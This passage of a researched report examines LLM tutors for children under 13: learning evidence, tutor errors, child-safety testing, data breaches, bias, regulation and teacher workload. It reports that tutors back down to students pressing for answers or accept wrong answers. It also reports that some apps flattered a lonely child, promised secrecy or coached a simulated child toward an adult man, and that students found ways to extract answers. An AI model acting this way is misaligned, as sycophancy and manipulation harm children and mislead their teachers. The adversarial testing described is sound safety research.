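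The students who got the answer immediately learned more than those who got hints. The students who got hints felt more encouraged, which seemed to help them learn, but they also needed three or more submissions on more tasks, and this repeated guessing cancelled out the benefit. Older research similarly found that feedback with the answer and an explanation usually helps students more than feedback that only marks work right or wrong. In one study, the students who knew least benefited most. Students using older tutoring software also learned to click through the hints until the last one gave the answer.

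Hints also take time, and they slowed practice in the NUMI trial. A tutor that answers every question with another question may get children to think for themselves, but it may also waste lesson time.

### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation is that students in Cao's trial had to attempt each task before they saw the answer, while students with GPT Base could ask for it before trying anything. Seeing the answer can correct a student's mistake only if the student has already made an attempt.

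Learning also depends on how students use the time that AI saves. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it, so students who wrote less read more. With homework, the time that AI saves goes to something else. Walker and colleagues describe a trial of Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

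The difference in task may matter most for schools. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning a topic for the first time and needed a good explanation. The Turkish students had just heard a teacher explain the topic and still needed to practice it themselves. Much of the math and reading work in K-8 is this kind of practice.

It is unsettled whether requiring students to make an early attempt of their own helps them learn. Walker and colleagues report a US trial in which this requirement made no significant difference to learning. In a German university trial, students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better than students who had to wait ten minutes for it, and both groups did better than students with only a textbook. The trials used different models, subjects and ages, and each of these could explain some of the disagreement.

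### When the tutor itself is wrong

Children can offload their thinking even to a perfect LLM tutor. Existing LLM tutors also give wrong explanations, misread a child's mistake, accept wrong answers, and give in to a student who keeps pressing for the solution.

Arithmetic errors are now the smallest of these problems. Gupta et al. (2025) note that GPT-4 could solve over 90% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Tutoring on the same problems is harder. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o tutor a simulated student on 30 of them and found flaws in six of the conversations. Only one contained a wrong answer. In the other five, the tutor gave the right answer without checking whether the student agreed, and two of those ended in nonsense. With so few conversations, the true rate of flawed ones could be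 anywhere from about one in ten to more than one in three.

The LearnLM trial in England suggests a lower error rate. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports five factual errors, or about one for every 70 conversations of ten messages, though the researchers did not check every draft.

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compares how expert tutors, novices and seven LLMs replied to elementary and middle-school students' math mistakes. Human raters had judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. On average, the larger models came close to the experts, and the novices did much worse. This result matters for schools that would otherwise rely on untrained tutors.

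But the models had faults that matter more for children. They pressed students to explain their reasoning less often than experts did, and their replies were longer and harder to read. They were also more polite, and more polite replies tended to get lower ratings for teaching quality. A nine-year-old who reads two sentences of praise before a correction may not realize their answer was wrong.

A tutor's worst fault is probably accepting a wrong answer, because the child then has no reason to recheck it. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 Turbo sometimes did this, so they chose a more tightly controlled tutor for their main comparison. Neither of these two tests measured how often a tutor backs down when a child insists on a wrong answer.

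Students keep finding new ways to get answers out of Khanmigo, and Khan Academy probably undercounts how often they succeed. Its automated judge misses 29% of these cases, so a reported rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 7%, assuming no false alarms. Its judge for math errors misses 41%, so a reported rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 3.4%.

Newer models should make fewer factual errors and probably guess better what a child was thinking. They won't necessarily be firmer about refusing to give answers, because that depends largely on the developer's instructions.

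### How much of this applies to children under 13?

The strongest evidence of harm comes from high school and university students. The youngest students in the Chinese study were in grade 7, aged about 12 or 13. The lower-secondary group lost the most, but the study was not a randomized trial. There is little randomized evidence on younger learners. Contractor and Reyes discuss a coding trial with learners aged 10 to 17 that found no loss on a later test without the AI, but its age range is too wide to show much about the youngest.

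The ALEKS result for fifth graders may look reassuring only because they weren't using chatbots for math. Rismanchian and colleagues think the effect grows with age because older students work with less supervision and have easier access to AI. A school that gives every ten-year-old a chatbot would remove the protection of limited access. The platform data also stop in September 2025, when middle schoolers' use of AI for homework was still rising fast.

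Guardrails should help, since a tutor that withheld answers did no measurable harm in Turkey, and middle schoolers in the NUMI trial did no worse a week later. But a child who uses a tutor with guardrails on a school tablet may also have an ordinary chatbot on a phone, so students may still learn less even if their school buys a safe product.

Young children may also be more vulnerable when they use these tools, since they are less likely to notice a tutor's mistakes. Some early evidence is encouraging, though. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a study in which primary pupils got better at word problems with a ChatGPT-based system that gave step-by-step support, but this is only one study.

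A trial could check for a loss as large as the Turkish one, 0.19 SD, at a reasonable cost. With classes of 25 and reliable test scores from the year before, it would need about 29 fifth-grade classes in each group. Detecting a loss of 0.05 SD, which would still cancel the gain from some practice programs, would take more than 400 classes in each group.

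## What other harms could reach a child?

A tutor could teach fractions well and still mishandle a message from a frightened child. It could also become a child's main confidant, leak a child's records, or work badly for children who speak another language at home. Researchers have rarely measured how often these harms happen to real K-8 children. Most of the evidence comes from testers who pose as children, which shows what a product can do when someone tries to make it fail.

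### Unsafe replies, and children in distress

A child can type anything into a math tutor's text box. Some of the model's replies contain things no child should see, such as sexual material or instructions for something dangerous. Others miss signs of trouble, such as a child writing "I don't really eat lunch anymore," which a filter for explicit words would not catch.

The most relevant test is Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which rated Gemini K–12, the school version of Google's chatbot, high risk. Gemini could recognize a clear crisis in a short chat, but it often missed signs of psychosis, mania and ADHD. It also stopped raising concerns when a tester insisted that nothing was wrong. In one chat it responded well to a statement about self-harm, but its next reply gave information that a child could have used to hurt themselves.

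Gemini treated every student marked as under 18 the same way, from kindergarten up, and its replies averaged an eleventh-grade reading level. Administrators could read the chat logs, but most teachers couldn't, and schools had no way to turn off conversations about mental health. Gemini did end some unsafe conversations on its own, which helps because its safeguards weakened as chats got longer.

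Google has since added a Gemini tab that helps students with their schoolwork and turned it on by default in schools that already allowed Gemini. Several administrators learned of the change only afterward, according to *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute.

Products built only for school seem to do better than Gemini, a general chatbot with a tutoring mode. Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media* reports that Common Sense Media rated Khanmigo low risk. KORA, a project that scores AI products on child safety, had one AI play a child and another grade the replies of 11 apps. Its report, *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, found that school apps handled conversations more safely than companion and assistant apps. The AI judge failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations, and seven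 of the apps gave the simulated child tips for building a closer relationship with a man in his twenties.

The underlying models did about as badly in KORA's separate test of 32 of them, failing in nearly half of the scenarios on average (Herlin, *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*). A tutor's safety therefore depends heavily on what the developer adds to the model.

In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) compared some of these additions. They tested ten models against an AI posing as students and teachers with hidden bad intentions. The models failed more often when the attacker could adapt over several messages than when it had only one. Telling a model that it was an educational assistant helped little. Explicit safety rules helped more, and separate filters with a list of school-specific risks helped most. Several of the models were small, and the best failed far less often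 than the worst, but a school can still reasonably ask a vendor which of these protections its tutor has.

#### Alerts to adults

The usual safeguard for a child in distress is an alert to an adult. OpenAI offers parents such alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, its version for 13- to 17-year-olds, launched in August. But Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that more than a dozen new accounts triggered no alerts, even when testers wrote explicitly about suicide. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them. ChatGPT also failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made.

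Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a different test, in which researchers linked four accounts for simulated 13-year-olds to parents in four countries. The British and Irish parents got a warning within 15 minutes, but the American and Canadian parents got none.

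A school should test an alert before relying on it, for example by sending a worrying message from a dummy student account and timing how long an adult takes to respond.

### What "no incidents" proves

A tutor may still produce harmful messages at a low rate even if, as vendors often say of their products, it has had no safety incidents. Suppose a district checks 3,000 messages from a tutor and finds none harmful. If the true rate of harmful messages were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore usually treat 1 in 1,000 as the highest rate consistent with that result. When no harmful messages are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages checked.

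If the district gives the tutor to 10,000 children and each receives 10 messages a week for 36 weeks, that makes 3.6 million messages a year. The clean check is still consistent with up to 3,600 of them being harmful. If those were spread randomly among the children, about 30% would get at least one.

| Clean messages checked | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful messages a year this allows |
|---|---|---|
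| 300 | 1 in 100 | 36,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 360 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 36 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But they assume that the checkers notice every harmful message. If the checkers catch only 60% of them, finding none in 3,000 messages rules out only rates above about 1 in 600.

The best-known clean record comes from the Eedi trial in England, where human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM drafted. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no harmful content in 3,617 drafts. By the same arithmetic, the true rate of harmful messages could be as high as 1 in 1,200, or about 3,000 a year in the imaginary district.

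The researchers later reviewed only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. Counting those alone would raise the limit to about 1 in 300, or 11,700 messages a year. That is probably too high, because the tutors had read every draft and would presumably have changed a harmful one.

A bigger limitation is that the children were 13 to 15 and doing math in class. At ten drafts per conversation, the 3,617 drafts would come from about 360 conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 included a child disclosing abuse or self-harm, there would be a 70% chance that the trial had no such conversation. The record suggests that LearnLM rarely produces something harmful unprompted in a math lesson. It provides very little evidence of how LearnLM would answer a child in trouble, so testers have to pose as one to find out.

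### Attachment and too much trust

A chatbot is always available, never gets bored and usually agrees. Children can easily start to treat it as a friend, and a company that earns more from longer use has a reason to encourage this. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 37% had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute.

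In KORA's tests, one app told a lonely 10-year-old that it would choose her every day, and added, "Secret's safe with me." Whether an app flattered the child predicted its overall safety better than any other behavior. But KORA's conversations were short, and a bond takes weeks to form, so the tests could show only whether an app encouraged a bond, not whether a child formed one. None of the tutor trials described earlier measured attachment. Tennessee's middle schoolers seldom wrote to Khanmigo, so they were probably at little risk of becoming attached to it.

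Developers can do a lot about this. Gemini K–12, despite its other faults, consistently told students that it was a computer and refused romantic roleplay. ChatGPT for Teens, however, talked like a friend to testers who treated it as a person.

Children can be harmed by trusting an AI too much even if they feel no affection for it. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds, in which Google's AI features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to information from medical institutions. Adults are misled this way too, but a fourth grader has much less knowledge to check an answer against.

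But warmth also seems to keep children working. About a fifth of the Eedi tutors' edits changed LearnLM's tone or persona, often to recognize the student as an individual. The cartoon teacher in Goblins may have drawn students in the same way. England's Department for Education, however, expects products to avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", except in short roleplay with a teaching purpose. Read strictly, that standard would rule out Goblins' cartoon teacher and perhaps even Khanmigo's name.

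Nobody has measured how much less children would learn from a plainer tutor. The strict rule seems the better choice for the youngest children, since they are the least able to tell a friendly program from a friend. Common Sense Media goes further and recommends no AI up to age 5 and directly supervised use from 6 to 12.

### Children's data

Older practice software mostly recorded answers and scores. An LLM tutor also collects whatever a child says about family, health or friends, and sometimes the child's voice. In KORA's tests, 10 of the 11 apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without any caution. The three cases below did not involve AI tutors, but tutor data could be lost in the same ways.

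#### PowerSchool: theft

Thousands of North American schools keep student records in systems run by PowerSchool. In December 2024, a 19-year-old college student used a stolen login to enter the company's customer support portal and copied the records of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, according to prosecutors. The files included names and addresses, and for some people Social Security numbers and medical notes.

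PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for the thief's promise to delete the data. A few months later, extortionists sent samples of it to individual school districts and asked for more money. Children can't change their birth dates or medical histories the way they could change a password. The only reliable protection is for companies to collect less data and delete it sooner.

#### Los Angeles's "Ed": a vendor that failed

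In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to guide students and parents through grades, attendance and assignments. The startup AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. About three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off.

A former AllHere engineer told the education news site The 74 that the system had put students' personal details into prompts that didn't need them, and had shared those prompts with other companies. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, a separate matter from student privacy. The company failed within its first school year of serving the district, which then had to work out where its students' information had gone.

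#### Character.AI: chats as an asset

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Brinsa reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users for permission again. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats.

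In early December Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, which a court still had to approve. The company said the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. A 12-year-old who had signed up with an adult's birth date would presumably count as an adult.

A company's next owner may not keep its privacy promises. A school contract should therefore say what happens to student data if the vendor is sold or fails, and set a date by which the vendor must delete it.

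Large companies aren't necessarily the worst at protecting students' data. Google doesn't use Gemini K–12 chats for advertising or to train its models, and Common Sense Media rated the product low risk on data. But the same testers found the chatbot unsafe for a child in crisis, a risk that a school would have missed if it approved the product on privacy alone.

### Unequal treatment

Models can work less well for groups who supply far less of the models' training text and speech. Speech recognition shows this most clearly. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black adults and 19% for white adults. Speech recognition has improved since then, but even recent versions of OpenAI's Whisper did very badly with Arabic-speaking children.

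Such errors build on each other in a reading tutor. If a child's dialect doubles the 5% false-rejection rate in the earlier example, the child gets 19 false corrections instead of nine or ten. The program may then assign easier texts and report to the teacher that the child is struggling.

Text tutors have problems too. Replies at an eleventh-grade reading level are hardest to follow for weak readers and children still learning English. Gemini K–12 sometimes described signs of ADHD as strengths, such as a "superpower", which could delay help for a child who needs it. When testers asked for fifth-grade fraction problems set in Africa, it placed every one in a village.

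Bias in AI tools could also harm children. *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media found AI assistants for teachers may carry "invisible bias". Chalkbeat reported at the time that the behavior plans these tools wrote differed depending on whether the student's name sounded Black or white. A teacher who asks for a plan for only one child would not see the difference.

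A developer can test whether a tutor treats children differently by sending it the same question hundreds of times, changing only the name, dialect or language, and comparing the replies. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* offers a public set of 2,312 child prompts in 23 languages that would help with part of this testing. For speech recognition, a school can ask for error rates on children like its own, because an average over all children would hide high error rates for some of them.

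### What the rules cover

#### The US children's privacy rule

The main US protection is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. It requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) expanded the definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers, which matters for tutors that could recognize a child's voice. It also added new security and deletion requirements. Most companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply.

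The FTC dropped two proposals affecting schools from its update to the children's privacy rule. As Bloomberg Law's *FTC Kids’ Privacy Rule Update Leaves EdTech, Students in Limbo* (2025) describes, one would have barred education companies from using pupils' data commercially, and the other would have let schools consent in place of parents in some circumstances. The agency left both out because the Department of Education was planning to change its own rules on student records. Schools can still consent on parents' behalf, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), but only under long-standing guidance, which is weaker than a rule.

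COPPA also protects only children under 13, which leaves out most eighth graders. And because it is a privacy law, it doesn't address bad advice that a tutor gives a distressed child.

#### England's standards

England's standards come closest to covering all of these harms. Under these standards, products should detect signs of distress, such as a spike in use at night or a phrase like "no one will help". They should then direct the child to a person and notify the school's safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection. Products should not flatter children or ask them to share feelings. Developers should test each new version before release, and they need a lawful basis to train models on pupils' data.

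The standards are guidance, though some of them restate duties that other laws impose. They call for filters to work "effectively and reliably" but set no figures, so two vendors with very different failure rates could both claim to comply. Their expectations for monitoring also conflict with those for privacy. A product can't warn a school about emotional dependence unless it monitors what each child says about feelings and family, and a thief or a company buying the vendor's assets in bankruptcy would want those records.

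#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. In education these include deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and watching for cheating in tests. Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, describes the law as regulating AI used on pupils rather than AI used by them.

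An LLM tutor may or may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer a student's learning, which is close to what an adaptive tutor does when it scores a child and picks the next exercise. A chatbot that only answers questions probably wouldn't be high-risk. The Act also bans schools from using AI to infer emotions from signals such as a child's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutor that inferred boredom from a child's voice would break that rule, while one that inferred it from typed messages probably wouldn't.

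#### Contracts

In the United States, contracts are filling part of the gap. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, wrote terms that districts can add to their agreements with AI vendors. Microsoft and Anthropic have accepted them, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. The terms ban training AI on student data, ban chatbots that foster emotional attachment, require notice of a data breach within 72 hours, and let a district end the contract and seek damages.

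Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned against AI in the city's classrooms, called the terms "a giant nothingburger" because they don't address her worries about learning and well-being. A district can enforce the terms in court, but they bind a vendor only where a district has added them. Microsoft says about two dozen districts have shown interest, out of roughly 13,000 in the country.

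## How much depends on the teacher?

An AI tutor that answers children's questions should give the teacher more time for other students, but someone still has to choose the problems, notice when a child stops working and read the software's reports. In most schools, that is the same teacher, so AI can either reduce a teacher's workload or add to it. Some of the better evidence of a benefit comes from tools that children don't use themselves.

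### Advice in the middle of a lesson

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested one of these tools with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors taught math by text chat. The students were in grades 3 to 6 in a large southern US district and had scored below grade level on the state test. They logged on at school and got whichever tutor was free. The company randomly assigned 900 tutors to have the tool or work as usual, and 783 of them taught 1,013 children over seven weeks in spring 2024.

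Suppose a fourth grader tells a tutor that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is bigger than 4. FEV's tutors often answered mistakes with a stock phrase such as "Please try again." Tutors with the tool could instead click a button in the chat window, and the software removed names, sent the last few messages to an LLM and showed three possible replies. For this mistake, one reply might ask how the child compared the numbers, another how many tenths each number has, and a third might suggest marking both on a number line. The tutor could send one, edit it, ask for a new version or choose from seven other teaching strategies. The researchers based the suggestions on how experienced teachers reasoned when asked to think aloud about students' mistakes.

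Each lesson ended with a short test, which students had to pass before moving on.

| Tutors | Lessons passed without the tool | Lessons passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

With the tool, the weakest tutors' students did about as well as the best tutors' students did without it. It cost about $20 per tutor per year.

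Tutors did not use the tool in most lessons. Wang and colleagues estimate that it raised the pass rate by 14 points in lessons where tutors used it, so an average gain of 4 points implies that they used it in roughly three lessons out of ten.

The researchers think the tool worked by improving what tutors said. Tutors who had it asked children to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less empty praise. But requests for explanations made up only about 3% of tutors' messages, so the increase was roughly one extra request every six lessons. Better wording in the other messages probably mattered too.

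Scores on the district's standardized test did not rise significantly, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting a gain because children switched between tutors with and without the tool. The researchers project a gain of 0.024 SD over a full year, which would move the median student up by one percentile point. The tool is cheap enough to be worth having for a gain of that size, but it would not make a weak tutoring program strong.

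### Less planning, more finished homework

Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, ran a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English schools. For ten weeks, some prepared lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds with ChatGPT and a short guide to using it, while the others agreed to plan without generative AI. The Education Endowment Foundation, which co-funded the trial, reports that the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on this preparation, compared with 81.5 for the others. An expert panel that did not know which materials came from ChatGPT found no difference in quality.

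That is a saving of 25 minutes a week, enough to give each child in a class of 25 one extra minute of individual help. The trial did not measure what pupils learned, and the panel judged materials on paper rather than lessons.

Teachers also struggle to find time for the data that software already gives them. ASSISTments' *Using AI to Close Learning Gaps* quotes a teacher who knows the data is there but says, "I just don't always have time to look at it." Walker and colleagues describe an eight-week trial with 874 teachers in which the homework site tried to solve this with AI summaries. Each summary was half a page of plain text that could replace the grid of right and wrong answers. It listed common gaps, students who might need support and topics to review.

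When teachers had access to the summaries, their students started and finished more assignments, but the students' scores did not improve. The researchers also found no significant change in what teachers did on the site. Perhaps teachers spoke to children who hadn't finished, which the site can't record. A teacher can learn from a summary that nine children have misunderstood ratios, but still has to find class time to reteach the topic.

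Home tutors may find it easier to act on this kind of report. In a Korean trial, 234 home tutors received weekly AI reports on their students' progress for 12 weeks, and the students' results improved. But Walker and colleagues note that "technology overload" reduced the benefit for some tutors.

### The Turkish teachers

Alp Sungu, who had worked on the trial of GPT-4 with Turkish high schoolers, later ran one with their teachers. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a ten-week study of 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 at a chain of private schools. Some teachers were randomly assigned to get a GPT-4o assistant that was adapted to the national curriculum and could help with planning, tests, feedback and other tasks. The rest taught as usual and could use other AI tools.

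Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 SD, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, an essay critical of how schools use AI, reports a loss of 0.129 SD for these students, enough to move the median student to the 45th percentile. That loss is about twice the gain from a year of the Khanmigo program in Tennessee.

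Kirschner adds that about two-thirds of the teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for finished materials, such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The median conversation contained only two teacher prompts. These teachers seem to have used the assistant much as a student might paste in a word problem and copy the answer.

These findings call for some caution. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that the researchers identified weaker teachers by their students' earlier marks, so some of those teachers may have been good ones with weaker classes. Many students also scored near the maximum on the exams, which could have hidden gains among the stronger classes. The researchers did not watch any lessons or analyze the materials, so they can't say for certain why motivation fell.

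Sungu suspects that the materials lost the teacher's personal style, which seems plausible because students may notice when a worksheet no longer sounds like their teacher. More practice with AI may not fix this, because the fall in motivation was larger among teachers who were already heavy users. Those teachers also became more pessimistic about AI during the trial.

### Why one tool helped weaker adults and the other didn't

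The tools differed in how much skill a user needed to check their output. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot compared a few one-line replies with a child's mistake on the screen. Judging whether a short question fits a mistake is easier than inventing the question. A teacher with a full set of AI-written lecture notes has to check the examples, the order of the ideas and whether the class is ready for them. That takes the same knowledge as writing a good lesson, so weaker teachers are less able to do it.

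The tools also replaced different things. Tutor CoPilot mostly replaced stock phrases and answers given too soon, which were easy to improve on. The Turkish assistant replaced some of the teacher's own preparation. A teacher who writes a lesson on fractions has to think about where children will go wrong, and is better prepared when they do. Sungu told Barshay, the Hechinger Report columnist, that checking and adapting AI material for his own university classes takes as much time as the AI saves him.

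Some of the contrast may come from the measurements, since the tutors' students took a short test right after each lesson, while the Turkish students took standardized exams. Tutor CoPilot might have looked much less impressive on an exam, as its MAP results suggest. Walker and colleagues also point out that neither study was designed to show which difference between the tools mattered.

The English and Turkish results are compatible. Both groups of teachers used AI mainly to produce materials, and the English materials looked fine to experts. The Turkish materials might have looked fine too, because the loss appeared only when researchers asked students and looked at exam results. A school that uses AI for planning should check what happens in lessons as well as how long planning takes.

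### Adults beside the software

When the software teaches the child directly, the adult's job is mainly to get the child working and to step in where the software fails. In 2024, Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues reported on experiments in which elementary and middle school teachers received weekly coaching on how to organize Khan Academy practice. Math scores rose, mostly in classes whose teachers kept up regular practice. Those teachers may also be better organized in other ways, but the coaching was randomly assigned, so the average gain is good evidence that supporting teachers helps.

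Other programs bring in extra adults. Thomas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring*, studied three low-income middle schools where remote tutors joined students by video once a week while the students practiced on IXL, i-Ready or MATHia, the successor to Cognitive Tutor. None of these products was an LLM tutor. Each human tutor worked with about four students. Students with tutors used the software more and mastered more skills than students who had only the software, and weaker students may have gained the most. The studies were quasi-experiments with 585 students in total, and the outcomes came mostly from the software's own records. The researchers estimated the cost at about $700 per student per year, which is far more than a $15 license but no more than a fifth of the cost of Saga's daily tutoring in Chicago.

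Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide tutors' time in a newer paper, *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*. They followed 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one school, who used IXL alone in the fall and IXL with remote tutors in the spring. Tutors checked on students in the lower half of their grade without being asked, for about 7.5 minutes per student each session. Students in the upper half could ask for help and got one to three minutes.

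In the spring, students near the middle of the grade spent 25% more time working and grew 61% more on the MAP test than in the fall. The researchers compared this growth with national norms for each part of the year, but no group kept using IXL alone in the spring, so a new unit or a more settled class could explain part of the improvement. The division of labor still looks sensible, because the upper half seemed to manage well with much less help.

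The strongest evidence that software can help one adult teach more students is a randomized trial that Gurung and colleagues cite. Each tutor had four students, and each day taught two while the other two worked on software. Students gained 0.23 SD over a year, compared with 0.26 SD in a separate trial of daily tutoring for Chicago high schoolers, and the program cost about 30% less. Software replaced the tutor in half of each student's sessions with little apparent loss, but each tutor was still responsible for only four students.

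Extra adults do not always help. Tennessee's classroom aides barely affected scores, and in the elementary reading trials by Robinson and colleagues, helpers increased use by only one to four minutes a week.

#### Showing the teacher who is stuck

A school that can't afford extra adults can try to direct its existing teacher to the students who most need help. Otherwise, confident students tend to get more of a teacher's attention because they ask for it. In 2018, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy with eight teachers and 286 middle schoolers. The students used tutoring software for an hour spread over two classes, and some teachers wore smart glasses that showed them each student's progress live as they walked around.

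The glasses drew teachers toward students who had started with the least knowledge, and the gap between stronger and weaker students narrowed. Thomas and colleagues say that learning gains tripled, but the trial covered only one hour of software use, and a gain that starts so small can triple without becoming large. The trial does show that live data can change what a teacher does during a lesson, whereas a report that arrives after school can only change the next one.

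### The work a tutor gives the teacher

*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this work. In spring 2025, 21 teachers in Washington State used Colleague AI with more than 600 students in grades 6 to 12. Four of the nine researchers worked for the company that makes it. The teachers wrote instructions for the AI, showed students how to use it, walked around the room during chats and read summaries afterward. They also planned a second version of each activity for students who opted out of AI.

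The researchers asked teachers for five to ten hours a week over the seven weeks, including research meetings, so ordinary use should take much less. Even so, four of the 25 recruited teachers dropped out at the start for lack of time. During the chats, students were more likely to treat the AI as entertainment or stop working when their teachers were less involved. Only about 28% of teachers reported high engagement from most of the class, and 66% reported mixed engagement.

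One teacher cannot check every LLM reply. If 25 children each get ten replies in half an hour, the teacher would have to check one about every seven seconds. In the trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 17 expert tutors shared the job of checking LearnLM's drafts and had to rework almost a quarter of them. FutureEd's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* still describes that trial as a step toward tutoring without a human supervisor.

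A classroom teacher can therefore review only a sample of chats, mostly afterward. No study has timed this work in ordinary schools. The estimate below assumes two half-hour sessions a week, ten minutes to choose and check the problems for each session, and five minutes per class to read the dashboard afterward. It also assumes that the software flags one chat in ten, that each flagged chat takes two minutes to read, and that log-ins and broken devices take five minutes of each session.

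| Minutes a week | Elementary teacher, one class of 25 | Middle school teacher, five classes of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking problems | 20 | 20 |
| Reading dashboards | 10 | 50 |
| Reading flagged chats | 10 | 60 |
| Log-ins and devices | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 180 |

The elementary teacher would spend 40 of these minutes outside lessons, and the middle school teacher would spend 130. Both figures are more than the 25 minutes that ChatGPT saved the science teachers in England on planning. Both teachers would have to take the time from planning, marking or their evenings.

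These totals could easily be wrong by half. A product that chooses exercises from each child's test scores, as Khan Academy did in Tennessee, would remove much of the time in the first row. Good summaries would shorten the second row. Teachers in Liu and colleagues' study said that a summary of students' common questions saved them hours of scanning, and rated it among the most helpful features. The time in the third row depends on the alerts. A filter that flags one chat in fifty would cut the middle school teacher's reading from 60 minutes to 12, but it might also miss a child in trouble. The table also leaves out the time needed to answer a serious alert, which could take a whole afternoon.

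### Large classes and new teachers

The table also omits the biggest demand, keeping children on task. A teacher who circulates for a whole half-hour session can give each child 72 seconds in a class of 25, or 51 seconds in a class of 35. The weaker students in Gurung's study got 7.5 minutes each, so giving 12 such children that much help would take three adults. One teacher could at best give everyone roughly as much help as the stronger half of that school received.

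A common argument for LLM tutors, that they free the teacher to work with a small group, makes sense in classes where the other children work well alone. In other classes, the teacher has to choose between helping the small group and supervising the 20 children using the tutor, some of whom are off task. Large classes have the most to gain from extra help, but their teachers are the least able to make sure that children use it.

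New teachers face the same problem with less time for dashboards, because they are still writing lessons that their colleagues have taught for years. They are usually also still learning to keep a class working. Liu's study can't show how they would cope, because nearly all its teachers had moderate or extensive experience of designing lessons. Even in that group, teachers who hadn't taught with AI before typically tried it only once and reported difficulties.

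Tutor CoPilot helped inexperienced tutors most, but they taught by text and could read three suggestions before replying. A new teacher facing 30 children can't stop to do that. The Turkish trial is also a warning against new teachers relying on AI to write their lessons. They would probably do better with an LLM tutor whose exercises match the school's textbook, a fixed time each week to use it, and an experienced colleague to read the flagged chats. Reading those chats for five classes would still take the colleague about an hour a week.

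## What have school systems decided, and on what grounds?

New York City does not allow LLM tutors in classrooms below grade 9 this year. Los Angeles, Norway and China have also restricted children's use of AI at school, while England and El Salvador have announced plans to expand it. All of them acted before anyone had good evidence about LLM tutors at these ages.

### New York City

On September 2, 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI. It covers 2-K (preschool for two-year-olds) through grade 8 for the 2026–27 school year. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrollment. The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade.

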